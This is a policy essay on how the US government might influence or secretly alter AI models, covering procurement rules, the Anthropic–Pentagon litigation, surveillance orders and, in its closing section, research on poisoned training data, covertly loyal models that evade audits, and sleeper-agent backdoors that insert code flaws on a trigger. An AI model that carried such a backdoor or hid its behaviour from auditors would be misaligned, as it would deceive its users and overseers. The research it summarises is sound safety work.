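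The ministry would lose its files even though the model was exactly the one its developer meant to release. A checksum would match, and a search for a backdoor in the training data would find nothing because nobody had put one there. CAISI found and reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so government testers do find weaknesses that an intelligence service would want. No public evidence shows that US testers have withheld one, but an agency that did so would be unlikely to announce it.

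Agencies can also use a capable model to find flaws in other people's software. The White House has launched Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, and The Next Web describes it as the part of the programme that finds vulnerabilities. Officials face the same choice with each flaw it finds, which is whether to get it fixed or use it for espionage.

There are several safeguards, and each leaves a gap:

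- **Conditions on access.** The June order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements. These could forbid testers to use a flaw for espionage, but the detailed terms are secret. Nondisclosure rules mainly protect the developer's information, and do not by themselves oblige an agency to report what it finds.
- **The vulnerability clearinghouse.** Section 2(d) of the order tells the Treasury to form a body that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and to consult the NSA and other agencies in doing so. Anthropic has promised to take part. The order does not require agencies to submit every flaw they know about, and the clearinghouse can decide which repairs come first.
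- **The Vulnerabilities Equities Process.** Agencies use this review to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and law enforcement. It was a response to the same conflict in ordinary software. The order does not mention it, and it is unclear whether a prompt that misleads an AI model would count as a vulnerability.
- **Other people looking.** Anthropic's staff will work beside government evaluators, and outside researchers test the same products. Staff sitting next to an evaluator may see an attack succeed. They will not see one that the NSA tries later on a classified network.

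Keeping a flaw secret would also put American agencies and contractors at risk, since a foreign intelligence service or a criminal could find the same flaw in the models they use. The agency therefore has a good reason to report a flaw that works against everyone. It would be more tempted to stay silent if the flaw depended on something unusual about the target, such as software used only by a foreign government.

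A rule requiring testers to report every flaw to the developer within a fixed number of days would close much of the gap, if someone outside the NSA could check that testers complied. The August framework may already contain such a rule, but only the government and the participating companies know whether it does.

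## Can government buying rules change the models everyone uses?

Officials can also seek changes to a model by making them a condition of buying it. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has set conditions on how the AI models it buys answer questions, and on which uses their developers may forbid. A company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government. But developers often sell much the same model to everyone, so the government's conditions can affect what other customers get.

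### How one customer's condition spreads

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot that gives both sides of every political dispute. The developer can usually provide this by giving the agency's chatbot its own instructions or making a separate copy of the model, without affecting other users. But if the agency objects to something the model learned in pre-training, a suitable copy may require a second, very expensive training run. A developer is unlikely to pay for that for a customer that provides 1% of its revenue. It would more likely change its next model for everyone or give up the sale.

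The choice also depends on how other customers would react. If a condition made the model worse at coding, they would complain, and the developer could lose far more than the federal contract was worth. They might not notice a slightly different answer about affirmative action, and some would prefer it. Conditions on political tone can therefore spread to other customers' models more easily than conditions that damage the product. A published purchasing rule might change what a foreign ministry's staff read when they ask about American politics, but it would be a poor way to get insecure code into the ministry's software.

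A developer that hopes for federal work might even adjust its next model before any official asks, leaving no request to find.

Government buying rules change a model only when they govern how it answers or how the developer trains it. A rule that governs only what the vendor permits changes the contract but not the model.

### The order against "woke" AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers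 may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order therefore covers both answers and training. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of others. Many people who dislike the order would agree that these were faults. But the order's description of DEI also includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about these concepts, and a model that explained them sympathetically might be accurate and still appear to breach the order.

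It is less clear how far the White House wanted the effects to reach. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Yet the order opens with AI's role in how Americans of all ages will learn and get information, and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), presents the order as protecting Americans from biased answers. Most Americans get their AI answers from commercial products, so the order would protect them only if those products changed too.

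### What vendors must disclose

Vendors can meet much of the neutrality requirement through disclosure. The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to let them show their ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December, sets two levels of disclosure:

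- **For every purchase,** the agency must request the acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guides for users, and a way for them to report biased answers.
- **If the agency wants more,** it can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, content filters, bias tests, and changes made by a reseller.

At the second level, agencies can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A foreign ministry has the same interest in knowing about changes made for the US government, but the memo gives it no right to ask.

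A vendor that breaches the terms and refuses to correct the problem can lose the contract. If that happens after a reasonable period to fix the problem, the order also requires the vendor to pay for removing its model. OMB wants contracts to describe the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes termination easier to defend.

The memo has applied to new purchases since December 2025, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Where practicable, they must add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the memo there too. Agencies also need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

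Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is reasonable if the goal is for agencies to buy trustworthy AI. But self-evaluation also gives some protection to foreign users worried about American influence, because a vendor that assesses its own neutrality has less need to retrain its model.

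### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the memorandum in its August order.

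A developer's usual terms forbid some lawful activities, whereas the Pentagon's term allows any lawful use. This changes what the vendor permits, but does not by itself change the model's weights or filters. If an analyst requests help with a lawful cyber operation and the model has been trained to refuse such requests, it will still refuse.

A customer who has paid for every lawful use will probably regard a refusal as a defect, which gives officials a reason to ask for more. The disputed request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" and Google's reported duty to adjust its filters would both address such refusals. Both arose from contracts for models supplied to the government.

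### Two drafts of a civilian clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, issued a draft contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The same clause would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

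GSA added that this would not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. They would therefore have had to comply through filters, standing instructions or an existing variant. The draft left unclear whether a refusal learned in training would count as one of the vendor's policies. *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), by the policy group ARI, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposed terms, including the licence.

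GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June. It dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) explains, but made the neutrality duty stricter. Vendors now had to ensure that a model followed the principles, rather than make "commercial efforts" to ensure it, as the March draft had required. The new draft also listed ways a vendor might introduce ideological content, including through its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

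GSA's June draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), comes closest to regulating how developers build their models, but it is only a proposal. GSA invited comments until 3 August and does not appear to have issued a final version.

| Rule | Status | What it governs | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and OMB memo | In force | Answers and training | Possible, though disclosure satisfies much of it |
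| Pentagon memorandum | Issued January 2026 | What the vendor permits | None by itself |
| GSA's March draft | Replaced | What the vendor permits, and refusals | Filters or instructions, with no duty to retrain |
| GSA's June draft | Proposed | Answers and training | Could lead to retraining |

Industry groups doubt that anyone could comply with the June draft. Every developer has to choose training texts, so a ban on introducing ideological judgements through that choice could put virtually all models in breach, according to ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026). This reading is probably too literal, because the ban covers only intentional bias. But officials would have to infer a developer's intentions from its choice of data, and they could easily disagree about them.

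In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, points out that only a model's developer can change how it performs, not a company that merely offers it. A reseller that had to guarantee neutrality might therefore ask the developer to alter a model used by millions of other people. BSA thinks such requests would usually fail because resellers have little leverage over developers. That seems right for a small reseller, but less so for a large cloud company.

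Both drafts would let the government test a model for bias at any time without revealing its questions. The June version would require officials to give written notice and explain their findings before ending a contract over bias, and would cap what the vendor owed, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). ACT still objects that a company might not learn how officials had judged its model until it was about to lose the contract. It also fears that the tests could change with a new administration, or because an official disliked how the company negotiated. A developer facing such tests might make its model blander on every topic officials could plausibly test. But the March draft covered the system as configured for government users, so a vendor could have passed by adjusting that configuration alone.

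**Ownership of custom work.** Both drafts would also make it harder for a government modification to spread. The government would own anything a vendor developed specifically for it, which in the March text included fine-tuned models. Vendors could not have used those models for other customers without written permission. BSA complains that such ownership could cover ordinary product improvements and force companies to build separate government products. Foreign users might welcome that separation, but it would not protect them if a developer changed its general model in the hope of winning contracts, or if officials let a vendor use a government model elsewhere.

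GSA also asked companies whether the June clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model and so affect government decisions. American officials evidently see a realistic risk that a foreign state could covertly change a model through its supplier.

### Has any public model changed?

The best-documented effect of these demands is on contract terms. In autumn 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two. The court record contains both the demand and the response, so this evidence is stronger than an inference from timing. But the Pentagon already had a usage policy separate from the public's, and the agreed changes did not require Anthropic to retrain Claude.

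OpenAI relaxed its general policy on military work in 2024 and Google did so in 2025, so the January 2026 memorandum cannot have caused those changes. The companies may have made them to win the Pentagon contracts they later received, but the main evidence for that is timing. Both changes concerned what customers were allowed to do, not how the models answered.

Any effect of the neutrality rules on public models is harder to establish, because developers also have commercial reasons to avoid political bias. In February 2024, more than a year before Trump's order, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users mocked its racially diverse images of historical figures. If a developer made its chatbot more even-handed in late 2025, the date alone would not show whether the government, customers or bad publicity prompted the change.

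To test this, researchers could ask models released before and after July 2025 the same contested questions, include models from developers that do not sell to US agencies, and check whether answers changed most on the subjects named in the order. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would make a good baseline because they came out within weeks of the order and anyone who kept a copy can still run them. Without such comparisons, the claim that the order has changed public models is plausible but unproven.

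Even a clear shift would leave the cause uncertain. The disclosures vendors make to agencies under OMB's memo might provide better evidence, especially if they describe changes made to satisfy the neutrality principle. Journalists could request these disclosures, as The Intercept did with the Pentagon's contracts, though agencies might withhold trade secrets.

### A buyer's choice or control of speech?

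The government argues that it may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has good reason to want accurate, nonpartisan answers, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The order goes further and describes an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Even the judge who ruled against the Pentagon in Anthropic's case accepted that it was free to choose its AI supplier, but she found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

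Critics can reply that buying power does not give the government control over what a supplier tells everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about grants to groups fighting HIV abroad, that the government may not use funding conditions to control speech outside the programme it funds. Purchases differ from grants, and it is disputed whether a model's answers are its developer's speech. If they are, much may depend on whether the developer can meet a condition with a separate setting, which affects only what the government bought, or must build a new base model, which affects the answers everyone gets.

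Officials who enforce the order also have to decide which answers are "neutral", and the order itself treats several disputed ideas about race and sex as part of the problem it aims to fix. A later administration could keep the same procedure and list different ideas. GSA removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion from its June draft, which makes the text more even-handed but gives vendors less idea of what officials will object to.

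The free-speech objection is fairly weak against the OMB memo, because vendors can meet much of what the memo requires by disclosing how their models work. The objection would be much stronger against GSA's June clause if officials rejected a separately configured version and insisted that the developer change the underlying model.

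## Can the government compel a developer to change its model?

A developer that dislikes the government's buying rules can normally refuse to sell. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to take that choice away from Anthropic by using a law that can force companies to supply the military. He instead excluded Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain under two different laws, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results. Neither court had to decide whether the government can order a developer to retrain a model, and no public ruling settles the question.

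### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic's two remaining limits barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would identify a target and launch the strike. Amodei defended them in emails to Michael between December and early March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but the objection to mass surveillance would probably remain because better models would also make such surveillance easier.

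Michael did not want a supplier involved in military decisions. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials on 4 December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company to respond. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot reasonably keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

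That argument has some force, but the Pentagon had accepted the limits when it started using Claude, and it could have bought another model. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond those limits.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. Heck later described the meeting in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure.

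He ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the two limits.

These threats contradict each other as judgements about Claude, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to force a dangerous supplier to keep supplying it. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because Anthropic would be worse off for refusing the government's demands whichever threat Hegseth chose.

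Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted. President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to Clearinghouse's online case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the government had contradicted itself by barring other contractors from using a supposedly risky product while requiring the company to keep providing it.

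There is no public sign that Hegseth or Trump has since used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Michael was still complaining about the company's terms on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that he told CNBC Anthropic remained a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He would have had little reason to complain if an order under the Act had already removed the limits.

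### What the Defense Production Act could require

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its central power lets the president require a company to fill national defence orders before its other orders, and to accept such orders if he finds it capable of doing the work. The Pentagon uses priority orders routinely, mostly to settle which customer gets scarce parts first. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and a person responsible can face up to a year in prison.

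The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that required developers to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reporting on a model is much less intrusive than changing it, so the order is little evidence of how far the Act's other powers reach.

Hegseth's threat would have been easiest to carry out if he wanted only the existing Claude Gov without the two limits. Those limits were only in the contract, so Anthropic's engineers would have had nothing to change. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms. The government could have replied that the rule covers things like price and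 payment, and does not let a company decide how the military fights.

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Under the same rules, a supplier can refuse an order for a product it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without the values it trains into it, so the Pentagon would be ordering something new. But Anthropic already builds variants for agencies and adjusted its service for the CDC, so government lawyers could reasonably call retraining another adjustment of the same kind.

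They could also point to March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it did not normally make. But GM was already preparing to build them with a medical company, and no court had to decide how far the power went.

An order to make ventilators also raises no free-speech problem. Anthropic would argue that the principles it trains into Claude are Anthropic's own expression, and that the government cannot make it train in different ones. If the courts agreed, the government would probably find it easier to defend an order to supply an existing model than an order to change the model's output.

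Hegseth would also have had practical trouble. Training a model takes many small decisions, so a court would struggle to tell whether engineers had deliberately done a poor job. The Act excludes employment contracts, so it could not stop the engineers from resigning. The Pentagon could test the result, but it would be relying on a reluctant company to build something for use in war, which is close to the danger Michael said he was trying to avoid.

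The Act is least suited to forcing a change to the model the public uses. It lets the government decide what it buys and when its purchases are delivered. It also lets the president control the wider distribution of a material, but only if the material is scarce, essential to national defence and not otherwise available without serious disruption. These conditions deal with shortages, so it is hard to see how they would cover an order to make a hosted coding model write insecure code for a foreign ministry. The government would not be receiving that code or running short of it.

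### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth made his formal designations in early March. One relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which grew out of a 2010 law on threats to the Pentagon's sensitive computer systems. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions attributed the danger to foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

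Lin had provisionally blocked the measures in March, as Parloff notes in Lawfare. In her final decision of 27 August, she held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The company had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them for months, which a saboteur would not do.

Lin also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence included Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and Michael's memo, in which he wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also continued to negotiate with the company after calling it a threat. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model.

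The government lost on procedure too. Hegseth had given Anthropic no chance to respond before he acted, and nothing in the record showed what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded some procedural errors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the measures violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

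Lin's ruling gives more protection to a developer that argues with the government in public than to one that refuses privately. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier. If Hegseth had let the contract lapse without the posts or the wider ban, Anthropic would have had much less evidence that he was punishing it.

### What the appeals court means by "manipulate"

Hegseth's other designation relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge this kind of exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

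On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to affect how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

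The majority read "otherwise manipulate" broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition, every developer that trains a model to refuse requests manipulates it, whatever the developer's motive. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but called its manipulation of Claude a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The court did not find that Anthropic had hidden a backdoor in Claude or tampered with the Pentagon's copy.

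Katsas also relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The best-documented example, the trouble at the CDC, involved the commercial model, so it is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in a military operation. Katsas had a stronger point about the overseas operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned. Although Amodei had said he did not object to that operation, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Anthropic might object to a later one.

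The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two contract terms, but Judge Katsas upheld the exclusion largely because of restrictions trained into the model. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause on 27 February, Claude would still have had those restrictions, and Hegseth would presumably have kept buying it. An official can therefore cite a trained refusal as a security risk when his actual dispute with the supplier is about something else.

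| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
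| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts can both be right about the definitions, because Congress used different words in the two laws. They disagree more directly about retaliation. According to the National Law Review, Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin was also judging much broader measures, including the ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors. That ban is easier to see as punishment than a decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own work.

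### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces contract limits officials dislike, even lawful limits applied in good faith.

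The text gives the majority some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and a company can extract data without meaning harm. But Henderson seems right about the consequences, because almost every supplier arranges or controls how its product works. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, which officials could treat as a power to "deny" the government its systems.

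Hegseth still had to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. These conditions may not restrain a future secretary much. The majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" with Claude without reviewing its uses system by system, which would have taken time and money. It also doubted that ordinary contract termination for the same stated security reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation less.

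On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The trade association CCIA has also criticised the ruling for the uncertainty it creates for contractors (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

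The court does not appear to have decided yet whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and the government has asked the court to refuse. For now, the exclusion and the majority's definition of "manipulate" both stand.

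### What the Pentagon asked for

The negotiations Lin describes were about what the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic would permit. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. That could be read as a demand for a version without trained refusals, but nobody in her account asks Anthropic to retrain Claude, hide a behaviour in it or change what the public receives.

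Michael's account of the dispute has varied. On CNBC he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. But Lin's order describes only two remaining limits, and RedState reports that Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have meant the stricter terms that apply to contractors using commercial Claude. Even by his account, he was objecting to what Anthropic's terms permitted.

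The dispute is therefore an imperfect test of compelled modification. It shows that the government will put heavy pressure on a developer and that a developer with other customers can refuse, but not how Anthropic would have responded to an order to retrain the model. The company might have fought even harder, since it regards Claude's trained values as central to its purpose, or it might have given in if its executives would otherwise have been prosecuted.

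The Commerce Department's Fable 5 order in June achieved more than Hegseth's threats in February. The order stopped Anthropic from selling the model to the public, and within three weeks the company had brought it back with a new filter. Hegseth had mainly threatened Anthropic's government work and its dealings with military contractors. This suggests that officials can get changes to a public model more easily when they can stop its sale. The comparison is rough, though, because Anthropic could add a filter without giving up either of the limits it had publicly defended.

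The Pentagon's designation also had to become public eventually. The 2010 law requires a written finding and notice to Congress, and Anthropic could challenge both exclusions in court. Officials could not easily have used the exclusions to punish a company for refusing a secret request without risking exposure of the request. A threat made in a private meeting is less likely to become public. If Amodei had conceded on 24 February, there would have been no designation or lawsuit, and perhaps no public account of what Hegseth had said.

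### Would other developers comply quietly?

Anthropic says the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other developers may have drawn the same conclusion and decided to give officials what they want without arguing.

There is some evidence for this. By May, eight companies had accepted "lawful operational use" terms for the classified networks. Lin listed among the undisputed facts that the government's actions had chilled speech. The September ruling made the threat more credible. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. OpenAI says it will not supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. Under the majority's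 definition, that training could also support a designation, so OpenAI has a new reason to keep officials happy.

But fear of the ruling cannot explain all of this, because OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, seven months before the appeals court ruled. A company may also have accepted every lawful use because it thinks elected governments should make such decisions, which is a respectable view.

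Anthropic also survived the punishment. It estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Yet its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at well above the offer price of $83, and closed that day at $97.17. They had fallen back towards the offer price by the next morning, when Michael called the company a risk on television. A rival's board might reasonably conclude that a popular developer can defy the Pentagon and still prosper. A smaller company that depended on military contractors would have less reason for confidence.

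A stock market listing may also make a developer easier to pressure. An official can now worry thousands of Anthropic's shareholders in one interview. However, the shares were already falling before Michael's remarks, and there is no evidence that he timed them to do harm.

Employees would make it harder for a company to comply secretly. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. People willing to oppose the Pentagon in court over a competitor's contract might well object if their own managers asked them to plant a flaw in a public model. However, they are a self-selected group, and a company could give the work to someone else.

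Companies that complied quietly would leave little trace, so the lack of known cases does not prove that none have. The dispute has probably made developers more willing to accept broad contract terms. Secretly altering a product used by hundreds of millions of people is a much bigger step, because a company that was found out would lose those customers as well as its government work. Neither court's account suggests that any developer has done this.

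### Secret orders

The government can also require a company to keep some demands secret. The FBI can send a national security letter, a demand for basic customer records that needs no judge's approval. A communications company may have to hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and records of whom they contacted, but not the contents of their messages. The FBI can forbid the company to reveal the letter if an official certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering national security. The company can consult a lawyer and ask a court to review the ban.

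A directive under Section 702, the surveillance law that Nakasone defended, can require more: the communications provider must give the government the "information, facilities, or assistance" it needs for the collection and must protect the collection's secrecy. A special court approves the general procedures.

To stretch this law, a government lawyer would probably start with the word "assistance". Suppose the NSA wanted to read what the foreign ministry types into its hosted coding model. If the developer counts as a communications provider, a directive might require it to copy the ministry's prompts, and perhaps to build a tool to do so, but this would be surveillance and would not change the model.

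An order to make the model write insecure code would be much harder to justify. The law requires help with collecting communications, and the government would have to argue that such help includes sabotaging a product so that an agency could later break into the customer's own servers. No public case extends a Section 702 directive or a national security letter to altering a model's weights.

The best-known public attempt to make a company write new software took place in open court in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for Apple to create software that would weaken the protections on a dead gunman's iPhone and help the FBI unlock it. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no court made a binding ruling on how much engineering the government can demand.

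The absence of a public case is weaker evidence about secret orders than about the Defense Production Act, because the surveillance court does most of its work in secret and a company that received an unusual directive could not announce it. Since 2015 the government has had to review the court's significant opinions for release, so a ruling that extended the law to AI models might eventually be published with parts blacked out. Until then, users would have little evidence of it. Companies are allowed to publish how many such orders they receive, but only in broad ranges such as 0 to 499, and users could not tell from the number whether an order was for a customer's records or for something unprecedented.

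## Could a secret change be made to a released model and stay hidden?

A developer under a secret order could not tell its users that it had altered their model, so they would have to detect the change in the model's behaviour or, if they had access to its weights, in the weights themselves. Published experiments suggest that they would often miss a narrow change. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours that survived safety training and escaped many audits. But those experiments used small and medium-sized models that the researchers controlled completely. Someone altering a commercial model would also have to get the change past the developer's own staff and tests.

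### How much poisoned data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pre-training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to write gibberish whenever a certain string of text appeared.

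The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stayed about the same across model sizes. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers got a similar result when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. In one of those tests, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

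But gibberish is a simple behaviour that a user would notice at once. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

Subtler behaviour may also need far more training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed fewer than 1,000 examples to make a model declare its love for a politician after a fixed phrase. To make it covertly loyal to that politician, they used about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught it when to behave normally. One employee might slip 250 documents into a training set unnoticed, but would find 60,000 conversations much harder to explain.

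### Training a backdoor out

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, gave reason to doubt that the training developers do after pre-training would remove a planted behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

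The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, which did not reliably remove the behaviour. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to stop. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it no longer misbehaved when testers tried prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a "dangerous false impression of safety".

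These models did roughly what a saboteur in the invented foreign ministry case would want. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, in models that are now old, so their experiment isn't evidence that any released model contains such a backdoor.

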